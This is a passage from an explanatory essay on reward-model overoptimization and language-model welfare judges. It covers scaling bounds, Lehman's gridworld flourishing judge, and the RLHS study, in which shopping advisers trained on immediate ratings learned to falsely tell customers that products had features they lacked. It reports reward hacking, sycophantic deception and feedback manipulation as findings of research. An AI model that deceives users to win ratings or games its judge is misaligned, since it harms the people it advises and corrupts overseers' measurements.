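With a budget of 8 nats, for example, no policy can beat the base policy by more than 4 standard deviations, however good its information is. This half explains why the 2022 curves first rise with the square root of the divergence. Statisticians have applied the same kind of argument to selective reporting. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) considers an analyst who computes many estimates and chooses one to report, and it bounds the resulting bias by how much the choice depends on the estimates' actual values.

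### How the data limit the gain

The second half counts responses and ignores the KL budget. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons involve at most 2M, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, and picking one of the others earns μ on average. At best, the comparisons reveal the exact rewards of the 2pM relevant responses, and the policy picks the one with the highest reward.

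Let Z be the amount by which the highest of them exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then e^(tZ) can't be larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all these responses, because the sum includes the highest one. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). The average of tZ is at most the logarithm of that, and dividing by t gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

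This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t works again. The two halves together give

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second half assumes the policy has more information than the data provides, since M yes-or-no answers don't reveal 2M exact rewards. But Aouad and colleagues describe a procedure that comes close to the bound. It takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, so 300,000 comparisons rank 774 responses completely. Replacing M with its square root halves the logarithm, so for large M the procedure falls short of the bound by a factor of about √2 at most. With noisy labels, reaching the same result takes more data, but the form of the law stays the same.

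### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that rewards are independent, which is false for real responses. A comparison between two town plans also gives information about similar plans, which is why people train reward models. The experiment tested the proxies on new responses to new prompts, where the theory, read literally, would predict no gain. The probability p has to represent generalization, but the researchers call it a stylized measure and don't estimate it. Most of the support for the law therefore comes from the measurements, and the theory serves as a helpful analogy.

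Normality matters less, because the law fitted even though the gold scores were not normally distributed. The researchers examined the scores for four prompts and found all four distributions skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0.

The proof also assumes that whoever chooses the comparison pairs doesn't know the rewards. If an expert knew the two best plans out of a million and put only that pair in the dataset, a single comparison could support an enormous gain. Real datasets often violate this assumption more mildly. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that developers most commonly draw several responses and have an annotator or a model pick the preferred and rejected ones. The paper cites earlier evidence that using the best and worst responses in a pool can improve reward-model training.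 When labels are expensive, choosing the pairs well may be a cheaper way to improve a judge than collecting more labels.

### How well the law fits

For each setting, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a + b·f(M) to the peak gains of ten proxies and compared four choices of f. R² is the share of the variation between proxies that the curve accounts for. These are four of the ten settings:

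| Proxy, labels, method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The headline R² of 97% to 99% for the logarithmic fit is for exact labels; with noisy labels, it was 94.7% to 96.3%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits badly in every case, so the results support slow, logarithmic growth.

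The results are much less clear on whether the square root belongs there. At 0.6B, the researchers' statistical test couldn't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. The test favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two forms are hard to tell apart because, between M = 600 and M = 300,000, √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M, deviating by only about 4% of its total rise.

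The experiment also tests only the data part of the formula. It varies M and records the best result up to 8 nats, so the evidence for the √K part still comes mainly from the 2022 curves. If a proxy's gold score was still rising at n = 8,192, its true peak is higher than the recorded one.

### Levelling off or falling

In the formula, gold scores level off at high K because the minimum stops changing once K exceeds ln M. But the formula only gives an upper bound on the gain, so actual scores can be lower. The procedure that comes close to this bound uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Because this proxy is right on average about the responses it selects, more optimization can't lower the expected gold score. It could with a trained reward model, which isn't guaranteed to be right on average about the responses it selects.

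For the trained proxies, the paper's written results cover only the peaks and don't give the size of any decline beyond them, but there is good reason to expect one. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can get steadily worse once n passes a critical value. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy has two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows in proportion to ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base policy's responses, because a larger sample also turns up rare responses that the model badly overrates. They construct cases in which the shortfall grows at that rate. They also found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased.

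### Setting a KL budget from the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow in step with ln(pM). If it grows more slowly, it misses possible improvement, and if it grows faster, it risks overoptimization. Since the divergence of best-of-n grows with ln n, the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons therefore allows twice as many candidates, which adds 0.69 nats of divergence.

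The rule gives the budget's rate of growth, but the starting level depends on p. For 10,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is 9.9 nats if p is 1 and 3.0 nats if p is 0.001. These correspond to best-of-n with about 54,000 candidates and 56 candidates, respectively. A developer who doesn't know p still needs gold scores at a few levels of optimization pressure to set the starting budget.

The analysis by Huang and colleagues gives a more cautious rule, in which the best n grows roughly as ε^(−2/3). If the squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, as it does in many simple statistical problems, n should grow as the cube root of M, so eight times the data would support only twice the candidates. The budget in nats is still logarithmic in M, but it rises a third as fast. This rule is meant for the worst case and may well be stricter than a typical judge needs. Its main input, ε, is fairly easy to estimate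 because it concerns the base policy's ordinary responses, not the rare ones that heavy optimization finds.

### When labels about welfare are scarce

If data are the limiting factor, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and so multiplies the attainable gain by √2, an increase of about 41%. If residents' comparisons of town plans cost $20 each (an invented price), the bill would rise from $20,000 to $20 million.

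The 41% comes from the formula without an intercept, but the fitted curves have one, and it can change the figure a lot. If the fitted gain reached zero at about 55 comparisons (another invented figure), the same thousandfold increase would multiply the gain by 2.7. If the gain followed ln M without the square root, and had no intercept, it would double. A million comparisons is also more than three times the largest dataset tested. Under any of these versions, the next thousand labels add far less to the gain than the first thousand.

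The experiment used chat data with a synthetic gold standard, so applying this to welfare judges is an inference. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work. Random errors in their noisy labels tend to cancel out as data accumulate, but a shared bias would not, for example if residents consistently underrated how much they would miss their allotments. Very small datasets may also do worse than the law predicts if the 2022 threshold of about 2,000 comparisons is real, although the 2026 paper, whose fits start at 600, reports no similar threshold.

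A council with money for 10,000 comparisons could train the judge on 8,000 and use the other 2,000 to compare optimized plans with unoptimized ones at several levels of optimization pressure. If the law does carry over, the council would lose about 1% of the attainable gain by using the smaller training set under the bare formula, or about 4% with the invented intercept. The 2,000 comparisons would give it some evidence of where the gold score peaks, which it could not get from the judge's own scores.

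## A language model judging flourishing in a simulated world

The experiments described so far optimized scores for chat answers. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) instead optimized a language model's assessment of how well a simulated agent's life was going. Because the agent lived on a small simulated grid, he could compare the result with a measure he computed exactly. This early experiment comes closer to a full test of a welfare judge than the chat studies, but the paper reports gold scores only for the end of each search, so it yields no divergence curve for the judge.

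The judge was davinci-003, an older text-completion model that OpenAI announced would be unavailable from 4 January 2024. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a current model would do as a judge.

Lehman criticized assuming that whatever people choose is good for them, which leads developers to optimize for engagement. As an alternative, he adopted the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's view of love as a practical skill with four parts: care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. The judge was his attempt to implement care.

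### Maslow's Gridworld

The simulated world, Maslow's Gridworld, has 8 × 8 cells and one agent. The agent has the five needs that the psychologist Abraham Maslow arranged in a hierarchy: physiological needs such as food and shelter, then safety, belonging, esteem, and self-actualization. Self-actualization means realizing one's potential, for instance through creative work. Each need has a level between 0 and 100 that drops by 1 at every time step, and the need counts as unmet below a threshold. The gold standard, which Lehman calls flourishing, is the number of needs met, averaged over the simulation, so the best possible score is 5.

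Some cells meet a particular need. Each has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how fast it meets the need. At a rate of 1, the need gains 7 points per step.

The agent follows fixed rules. To meet its lowest unmet need, it walks to the most salient cell it remembers for that need, or explores if it remembers none. It stays there until the need reaches 100 or a lower need falls to 0. It remembers where cells are but never learns that an attractive cell is bad for it.

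In the supportive version of the world, salience is proportional to replenishment, so the agent does well by going to the cells that attract it. The adversarial version adds belonging cells with high salience and low replenishment to represent products engineered to hold attention.

The world's rules explain why these cells trap the agent. At a rate of 1, a need gains 7 points per step and loses 1 to decay, so it fills from empty in about 17 steps. At a rate of 0.25, the lowest that Lehman describes for a representative run, the net gain is 0.75 points per step, and filling the need would take 133 steps. But a full stomach empties in 100 steps, so the agent has to go back and eat before it has filled its need for belonging, and it seldom reaches esteem or self-actualization. Below a rate of 1/7, the need would decay faster than the cell could fill it.

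Across 40 runs, flourishing was lower in the adversarial world, and it fell further as Lehman reduced the replenishment rate of the added cells. Engagement, roughly the time an agent spends meeting needs rather than wandering, was higher in the adversarial world.

### The engagement and flourishing curves

Lehman built the adversarial world by hand. In a second experiment, he started from the supportive world and ran a search for changes that would increase engagement.

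The search used a genetic algorithm with a population of 30 candidate worlds. In each generation, it discarded the worse half and replaced them with altered and recombined copies of the better half. The algorithm could change the number of cells of each kind, as well as the salience and replenishment rate of one added type of belonging cell. This type was harmless at first because it started with the same values as the ordinary cells.

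Engagement and flourishing rose together at first. Then flourishing fell while engagement kept rising, as the search settled on worlds full of belonging cells with high salience and very low replenishment. This is overoptimization, with optimization pressure measured in generations of search rather than nats.

The two measures probably agree early on because the agent wastes less time wandering in worlds with more cells, which raises both. Once wandering is rare, the main way left to raise engagement is to lengthen each visit, and visits last longer when a cell meets the agent's need more slowly.

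The engagement-optimized worlds also had many cells for food and safety but few for self-actualization. Lehman explains that an agent with easy access to food and safety can return sooner to the belonging cells. An observer who checked only the two lowest needs would have concluded that these worlds were good for the agent.

When he ran the same algorithm to optimize flourishing itself, engagement rose too. A world can therefore be both engaging and good for the agent, but a search that optimizes only engagement won't necessarily settle on such a world.

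### From an event log to a yes or no

No one can measure a real person's flourishing from a simulation, so in the next experiment Lehman withheld the gold measure from the optimizer and used a language model as the judge instead. The model judged flourishing from text in three steps, without access to the grid.

First, a program turned the agent's movements into a log of everyday activities. A visit to a food cell became a meal, and a visit to a self-actualization cell might become writing poetry. A visit to an ordinary belonging cell became "met with friends", while a visit to one with high salience and low replenishment became "browsed social media". In the log Lehman prints from the adversarial world, the person repeatedly goes to work for 75 minutes, browses social media for 280 minutes, and eats for 75 minutes, so social media takes up about two-thirds of the logged time.

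Second, davinci-003 summarized the log in a few sentences, with attention to what had taken up most of the time.

Third, a separate prompt gave the model only that summary and asked whether, from the perspective of a trusted friend, the person was "growing towards living their best life". The model had to answer yes or no, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes". An optimizer can use this probability to detect smaller improvements than a yes-or-no answer would show.

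On a fixed test, the judge was perfect. It answered yes for all 15 runs of the supportive world and no for all 15 of the adversarial one, while an earlier model, davinci-002, managed 86% on each. (Fifteen is a small number. A judge that was wrong 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 15 right in a row.)

The log made the test easier than it looks. The judge didn't have to infer from the agent's behaviour which belonging cell was worse. The labels already showed the difference, and any model trained on ordinary text has learned the common view that five hours of social media a day is worse than an evening with friends.

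### Optimizing the probability of "yes"

Lehman then searched for worlds that made the judge as confident as possible. Because each evaluation required calls to a paid model, he replaced the genetic algorithm with a cheaper method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It starts with random settings, splits the results into a better and a worse group, and then favors new settings that look more like the better group than the worse one (Watanabe, 2023, *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*). Lehman made 15 independent runs of 20 evaluations each. Each evaluation averaged two simulations to reduce noise, and each run returned the world to which the judge gave the highest probability of "yes".

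| What the search maximized | Average flourishing, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Engagement | 2.38 |
| Flourishing itself | 3.40 |
| The judge's probability of "yes" | 3.60 |

The judge was clearly a better target than engagement. The agent ended with more than one additional need met on average, and it also did better than in the original supportive world. This is a success for a judge that had no training on the gridworld and no access to its rules.

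Oddly, in the last two rows, the judge's search ended with more flourishing (3.60) than the search that maximized the gold measure directly (3.40). A perfect search for the gold measure could not have ended lower. Lehman gives no reason for the reversal, but his appendix says that the judge's search did not reach the levels of flourishing that the earlier genetic algorithm had found. Worlds above 3.60 therefore existed, and neither search found them.

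Chance may account for some of the gap. The difference of 0.20 was significant at the 5% level, but the evidence for it is far weaker than in the comparison with engagement.

Noise is another candidate. Two simulations give only a rough reading of how good a world is for the agent, because the layout and the exploration are partly random. With 20 random candidates and bell-curve distributions, picking the highest score brings an expected true gain of

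$$1.87 \times s \times r$$

where s is the standard deviation of true flourishing across worlds and r is the correlation between the score and true flourishing. Suppose s is 0.5. If a two-simulation reading of flourishing has a correlation of 0.7, the gain is 0.65. If the judge's score has a correlation of 0.8, the gain is 0.75 and the judge wins, although the other search was aiming at the right quantity. (All three inputs are invented.)

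The judge might not be less noisy, since it depends on simulations too. But a short summary may be much the same whether the agent took ten steps or thirty to find a cell, which would filter out some of the luck. Rescoring each candidate world over many simulations would show whether the judge is less noisy.

### What twenty evaluations can show

If all 20 evaluations were random draws, each run would amount to best-of-20, which is about 2.05 nats by the usual formula. This may be close to what happened. Lehman used the software package hyperopt, and the documentation of Ray, a library that includes a wrapper for it, gives a default of 20 random evaluations before the guided search begins. Lehman doesn't state his setting, but if it was also 20, the guided search never started.

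Each run against the judge evaluated fewer than 30 worlds, so the search would have been short even if it had been fully guided. Watanabe treats about 200 evaluations as a restrictive budget. In one of his demonstrations, neither of two versions of the method had tried a point near the best region after 50 evaluations, and the better version needed about 100. The genetic algorithm that exposed the failure of engagement had 30 worlds in its first generation alone.

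The judge's scale also limited the optimization pressure. Lehman reports that the probability of "yes" quickly rose above 0.999, leaving little room to grow. Worlds at this ceiling are nearly tied, like the town plans that all earn a 10. If a fifth of random worlds reached the ceiling (an invented share), selection by the judge would level off at about 1.6 nats.

The result of 3.60 is therefore good evidence that the judge was a useful guide under light selection, but almost no evidence about heavy selection, where engagement went wrong. Lehman suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with a finer one, or measuring how close the summary's numerical representation is to that of a sentence about a person who is growing. Either change would make the experiment more informative. It would also remove the ceiling that may have protected the agent, because a search could then keep improving the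 summary's wording long after the life it describes had stopped getting better.

### A judge that disapproves of social media

Lehman built some agents to represent people who do well on social media. For these growth-responding agents, the social media cell has high replenishment, and once belonging is satisfied, it also meets esteem and self-actualization needs, as an online community of artists might. For addictive-responding agents, the same cell is a trap. Both kinds spend long hours there, so their logs look alike, and the judge classified both as failing to flourish.

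Lehman's repair was to ask them. A language model played the user, with a prompt describing one of the two characters, and another played an interviewer who asked how the activity felt and whether it contributed to the person's growth. The model then summarized the conversation and answered a yes-or-no question like the earlier one. It told the two kinds of agent apart without error across 15 runs of each. (One appendix names davinci-003 as the model for this experiment and another names davinci-002, which Lehman says did significantly worse.)

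This repair is sensible, but it was easier to carry out with simulated users than it would be with real ones. The prompt for the addictive character described it as easily addicted to social media and prone to feeling inadequate when browsing, and the interviewer then asked how browsing had felt. A real user may not know, or may not want to say. Lehman stresses how poorly people understand what would fulfil them. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing language models for well-being, recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals, because what a user endorses at the end of a conversation can differ from what helps in the long run.

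Lehman expected the repaired judge to work under optimization because it reliably separated the two kinds of agent, but he left the experiment to future work. It may not work, because a system that earns its score from people's answers can raise the score by changing the answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on feedback from simulated users can produce harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. A search over grid layouts couldn't manipulate the character this way, since the character's prompt is fixed, but an interviewer trained to get favourable answers could.

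### Whether an optimizer could exploit the error

The judge's known error is a wrong rejection, meaning it gives a low score to a life that is going well. An optimizer selects for high scores, so it passes over worlds that the judge undervalues. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) supports this with an experiment that trained a small model on mathematics problems, using language models as judges. The first flaw the model exploited was predictable from how often its answers already contained the flaw multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepted it, and wrong rejections add nothing to that product.

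It can still do harm. Suppose a growth-responding agent lives in a world with a social media cell that meets three of its needs. A search for a higher probability of "yes" might replace that cell with one labelled "met with friends", which meets only belonging. The swap would raise the judge's score but could lower the agent's flourishing, unless other cells made up the loss. As in Neth's examples, the outcome depends on how much of the undervalued good people start with.

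A wrong acceptance would be more dangerous. If the ordinary belonging cell's replenishment rate were cut to 0.1, the agent would spend hours with friends and come away as lonely as before. The log would still show "met with friends", so the judge would very likely approve. Nobody has run this version. In the search space Lehman describes for the engagement experiment, the replenishment rate could change only for the added type of belonging cell, and he describes no other space for the judge. If the log called the added cells social media, the judge's prejudice against social media happened to favor the right verdict wherever the search could lower the replenishment rate.

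*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise, and reward hacking as optimization that increases the bias. If a judge gives higher scores when the words "met with friends" appear, that is a bias, and it stays harmless until the optimizer can produce those words without producing the friendship.

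Judges of real text can be gamed in more ways. In one rubric from Hilliard and colleagues, referring to any principle of the relevant dimension of flourishing has a weight of 3, but considering long-term effects has a weight of only 1. A model trained on that rubric might learn to mention principles just to raise its score.

### Welfare by stipulation

Unlike the synthetic gold models in the chat experiments, the gridworld's gold standard comes from the simulation's internal state, so it can't share a language model's mistakes. It also takes almost no computation.

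The drawback is that Lehman decided what welfare is. He doesn't claim that Maslow's hierarchy is true, only that it is a simple example of a richer psychology than revealed preference. But the figure of 3.60 means that an agent had 3.60 of five listed needs met under rules he wrote, which isn't evidence that the judge would recognize a good human life. Maslow's list also has no separate place for autonomy, so an agent could score a full 5 even if someone else had arranged every detail of its surroundings.

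Lehman recognizes the danger of paternalism and includes respect for autonomy among the principles a better system would follow. He expects several interlocking principles to resist overoptimization better than one number does, although the experiment maximized one number. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want AI systems to support flourishing but warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize, because they think people should direct their own lives.

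The agent's fixed rules matter as much as the list of needs. In a later experiment in the same paper, the agent looks for romantic partners and is at first most attracted to a type that is bad for it. Lehman gave this agent self-awareness that grows with each unhappy cycle and weakens the attraction. A simulated relationship app speeds up the learning, but an agent without the app eventually catches up. The agent in the engagement experiment could not learn this way and kept returning to the bad cells throughout the simulation. If it had been able to learn to avoid them, engagement might have been much harder to separate from flourishing in the same search.

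## Shopping advice: satisfaction against what the purchase was worth

In Lehman's gridworld, the search could change the agent's life but not how that life was described to the judge. A shopping assistant has more freedom because it writes the text the customer judges it by. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give advice that customers would like, then checked what the resulting purchases were worth. Satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero.

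The proxy in this experiment is a simulated customer's rating at the end of the conversation. The customer is a narrow kind of welfare judge, since it rates how well the conversation served one person. The gold standard is the value of the purchase, which a formula calculates from facts that the customer can't see.

### Advisers and customers

The experiment has three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. For each conversation, a program picks a category and builds three options, each with a price and eight features. The description of each feature can be positive (8K resolution), negative (4K resolution) or unspecified, so a television can be described in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways.

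The adviser sees the full table of features, but the customer doesn't. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the adviser about it. In some versions the customer can't see the prices either, or wants the cheapest suitable option.

The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. After each conversation, it bought one of the three options or nothing. To produce training data, it visited two stores and picked the one with the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated another 1,200 scenarios for testing.

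The researchers trained some advisers with PPO against a reward model, and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons. The simulated customer also rated the service from 1 to 5, and they rescaled this rating to a range of −1 to 1.

Under the rating instructions, a 1 was for a chatbot that gave misleading or incorrect information, and a 5 was for one that was clear, accurate and very helpful. But the customer could not check a claim about resolution when rating the chatbot, so a confident false answer could be rated as highly as a true one.

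### The purchase-utility rule

A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an item that lacks the required feature gets −1. For a suitable item, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable item available, divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest suitable item costs $400, a customer who pays $500 for another suitable item scores 400/500 = 0.8, and one who buys the $400 item scores 1.

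The first version of *RLHS* (2025) used a slightly different rule, which applied the price ratio only to customers who had asked for a low price and gave everyone else a full 1 for any suitable item.

Even a perfect adviser can't bring the average to 1, because some customers face three unsuitable options and do best to leave. If the program picks the three kinds of description equally often, and an unspecified feature counts as missing, the chance that no option is suitable is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so the best possible average would be about 0.70.

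### High ratings and bad purchases

The first version of *RLHS* gives these results for Llama-2-7B in the marketplace. "Hindsight" means the customer learned something about the outcome before giving the feedback used in training.

| Training method | Feedback | Rating (−1 to 1) | Utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
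| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original five-point scale, so the customers were almost as happy as the scale allowed. But a utility of −0.71 means that between 71% and about 86% of them bought something unsuitable. The share must be at least 71% because only unsuitable purchases score below zero, and if it were above about 86%, the other customers' scores could not have raised the average to −0.71. A customer who ignored the adviser and left the store would have scored 0.

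In one conversation, the customer needed an 8K television, but the three available, at $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, were all 4K. The adviser trained on immediate feedback claimed that the first and third were 8K. The customer bought the first and was pleased to have saved $465 compared with the third. The adviser trained with partial hindsight said that none of the three was suitable, and the customer bought nothing. Under the utility rule, the false answer lowered the customer's utility by one point.

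The paper describes the fall in utility as steady and mentions no initial improvement. In the 2022 chat experiments and in Lehman's search for engagement, the gold score rose at first, so a developer who stopped in time would have gained something. In the shopping experiment, stopping early only limits the damage, probably because a false "yes" pleases the customer from the first round of training. Lying can therefore raise satisfaction even while the adviser still has honest ways to please people.

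A synthetic gold standard like the one from 2022 could have failed to reveal the problem. If Liang and colleagues had used the simulated customer's immediate ratings as the gold score, the training would have looked successful. The table of features revealed the problem because no conversation could change it.

Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern for restaurants and courses. After training on marketplace conversations alone, the immediate-feedback advisers did worse than the original models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, while the hindsight advisers did better than the originals.

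### What a "yes" from the adviser is worth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, measured how the advisers' claims changed. It took the cheapest of the three options in each scenario and varied what the adviser knew about the feature the customer wanted. The option had the feature in 1,200 scenarios and lacked it in another 1,200, and the adviser had no information in a further 1,200. The table gives the share of answers in which Llama-3-8B claimed the option had the feature.

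| What the adviser knew | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the reliability of a "yes" can be calculated directly from the rates of positive claims. Before training, 73% of positive claims were about an option that had the feature according to the adviser's information (87.5 out of 87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8). After training, the figure was 39%, hardly better than the 33% a customer would get by guessing. A "yes" had become much less informative, even though the adviser gave it more often than before when it was correct.

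The researchers also estimated the adviser's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to each answer to a multiple-choice question. Training changed these beliefs much less than it changed the adviser's claims. So the adviser hadn't become confused about which televisions had 8K, and a developer who tested only its knowledge would have found little wrong.

These results help explain the fall in utility, but they aren't an independent replication. The two papers share four authors, and *Machine Bullshit* used the advisers trained in the earlier experiment.

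### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues trace the failure to the moment at which the customer gives feedback. At the end of a conversation the purchase hasn't yet had any consequences, so a rating depends on what the customer expects to happen. They call this the foresight value. The hindsight value replaces the customer's beliefs about the world with those of a separate model that predicts outcomes, called a world model. In simplified notation:

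$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the customer's expected utility in that world, given what someone in that state of mind will do. The two values differ only in where s comes from. The first uses the customer's belief b, which depends on z and therefore on what the adviser said, while the second uses the world model's prediction P, which depends on the information w. If w leaves out the conversation, nothing the adviser says can change the prediction.

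Suppose that after the conversation a customer thinks a television has 8K with probability q. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of buying is

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1$$

Suppose the television is really 4K, and the adviser's false claim raises q to 0.9. The customer buys it, and the foresight value is 0.8. With an honest adviser, the customer would not have bought it and the value would have been 0, so training on foresight rewards the lie. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1 and honesty is still worth 0, so training on hindsight favors honesty.

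Under hindsight, the adviser can still influence the customer, because z determines what the customer buys. But it gains from this influence only if the purchase turns out well, so inflating the customer's expectations no longer helps by itself.

To train this way, the researchers let the simulated customer decide, revealed the outcome, and only then asked which store had given better service. They named the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the RLHS of the title. The customer received either limited information, such as whether the purchased item had the required feature (partial hindsight), or full information (oracle hindsight).

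### The limits of simulated hindsight

An adviser can learn to exploit what partial hindsight leaves out. In an example from the paper, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. The first two options had adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770. The third cost $584, but the table didn't show whether it had them. The partial-hindsight adviser told the customer that only the $950 machine was suitable. The customer bought it and, on checking, would have found that it had adjustable racks. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but partial hindsight gave the customer no reason to complain because it revealed nothing about the second machine. The immediate-feedback adviser did worse and sold the customer the third machine.

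The method also depends on the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that the model's errors don't give the adviser an incentive to deceive, because the errors are independent of what the adviser says. They are right about deception, but hindsight doesn't remove the ordinary errors of a proxy. If the world model wrongly represented every television of a certain brand as having 8K, an adviser could score higher by recommending that brand.

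Those errors hardly matter in the marketplace, because whether a television has 8K is an entry in a table, and the first version of the paper describes the system as giving the customer the ground truth. A judge used by a town council would need someone to simulate residents' lives after the allotments have gone, which is about as hard as judging the plan itself.

Time is a further difficulty. The researchers prove a bound on how far hindsight over N periods can misjudge the difference between two advisers. If the utility of a single period varies within a range of width D, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the error is at most

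$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} D}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the most that all the later periods together could contribute. It shrinks exponentially in N, at a rate that depends on γ. With monthly periods, γ = 0.99 and D = 1 (invented values), two town plans could differ by at most 100 in total. After a year of hindsight, the periods still to come could account for up to 88 of the 100. Getting that figure down to 10 takes about 19 years. The bound describes the worst case, and the effects of most plans would become clear sooner. Still, the theorem is much more reassuring for a television, whose faults a buyer can notice on the first evening, than for a housing estate.

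### Two hundred human shoppers

The researchers then tested two of the advisers on people. They recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, a site for online studies, and used ten scenarios drawn at random from the test set. In each scenario, ten people dealt with a Llama-3-8B adviser trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and ten dealt with one trained on partial hindsight.

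Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price. The adviser had generated its answers beforehand. The participant bought something or left, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Average result | Immediate-feedback adviser | Partial-hindsight adviser |
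|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two advisers were nearly equal, although the immediate-feedback adviser left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest adviser. Learning a single fact about the purchase was enough to make people's second ratings of the two clearly different. According to the first version of the paper, the immediate-feedback adviser gave false information in 80% of the scenarios and the honest adviser in none.

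The study is less conclusive than its p-values suggest. The researchers report p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility, which is about what one gets by treating the 100 people in each group as independent. But people in the same scenario who asked the same question read the same prepared answer, so for comparing the two advisers the sample is closer to ten scenarios than to 200 people. Even if the hindsight adviser had done better in all ten, a simple sign test would give p = 0.001, and the paper reports that it did better in most of them. The difference is very probably real, but its size could change a lot with another ten scenarios.

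The participants also had little at stake. They earned $1.10 for about five minutes, and someone else had told them to want 8K. Their second rating is a small-scale version of a delayed human report, taken a minute later instead of months later.

### Whether a simulated customer is good enough

Apart from this study, a language model played every customer in the experiment. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's in ten scenarios from the training set, with 30 participants in each. The model preferred the same store as most participants in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

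Ten scenarios is a small sample, as were the fifteen runs in Lehman's test. The scenarios also came from the training data, so the check covers advisers' conversations from before optimization but not the far more misleading ones afterwards. Agreement with people is only partly reassuring, because it means that the model gives high satisfaction ratings about as readily as people do, and training exploited that weakness.

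Other work on sales agents gives mixed evidence about simulated customers. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a benchmark on which two customer simulators gave the same sales models scores that correlated at only 0.24. At that correlation, one simulator's scores account for about 6% of the variation in the other's, so an adviser's rating may depend heavily on which model plays the customer. But *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models that learned to write product descriptions for simulated customers also became better at getting real people to buy. Persuasion therefore seems to carry over from simulated customers to real ones, at least in direction, though exact figures such as −0.71 deserve less trust.

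### The case as evidence about welfare judges

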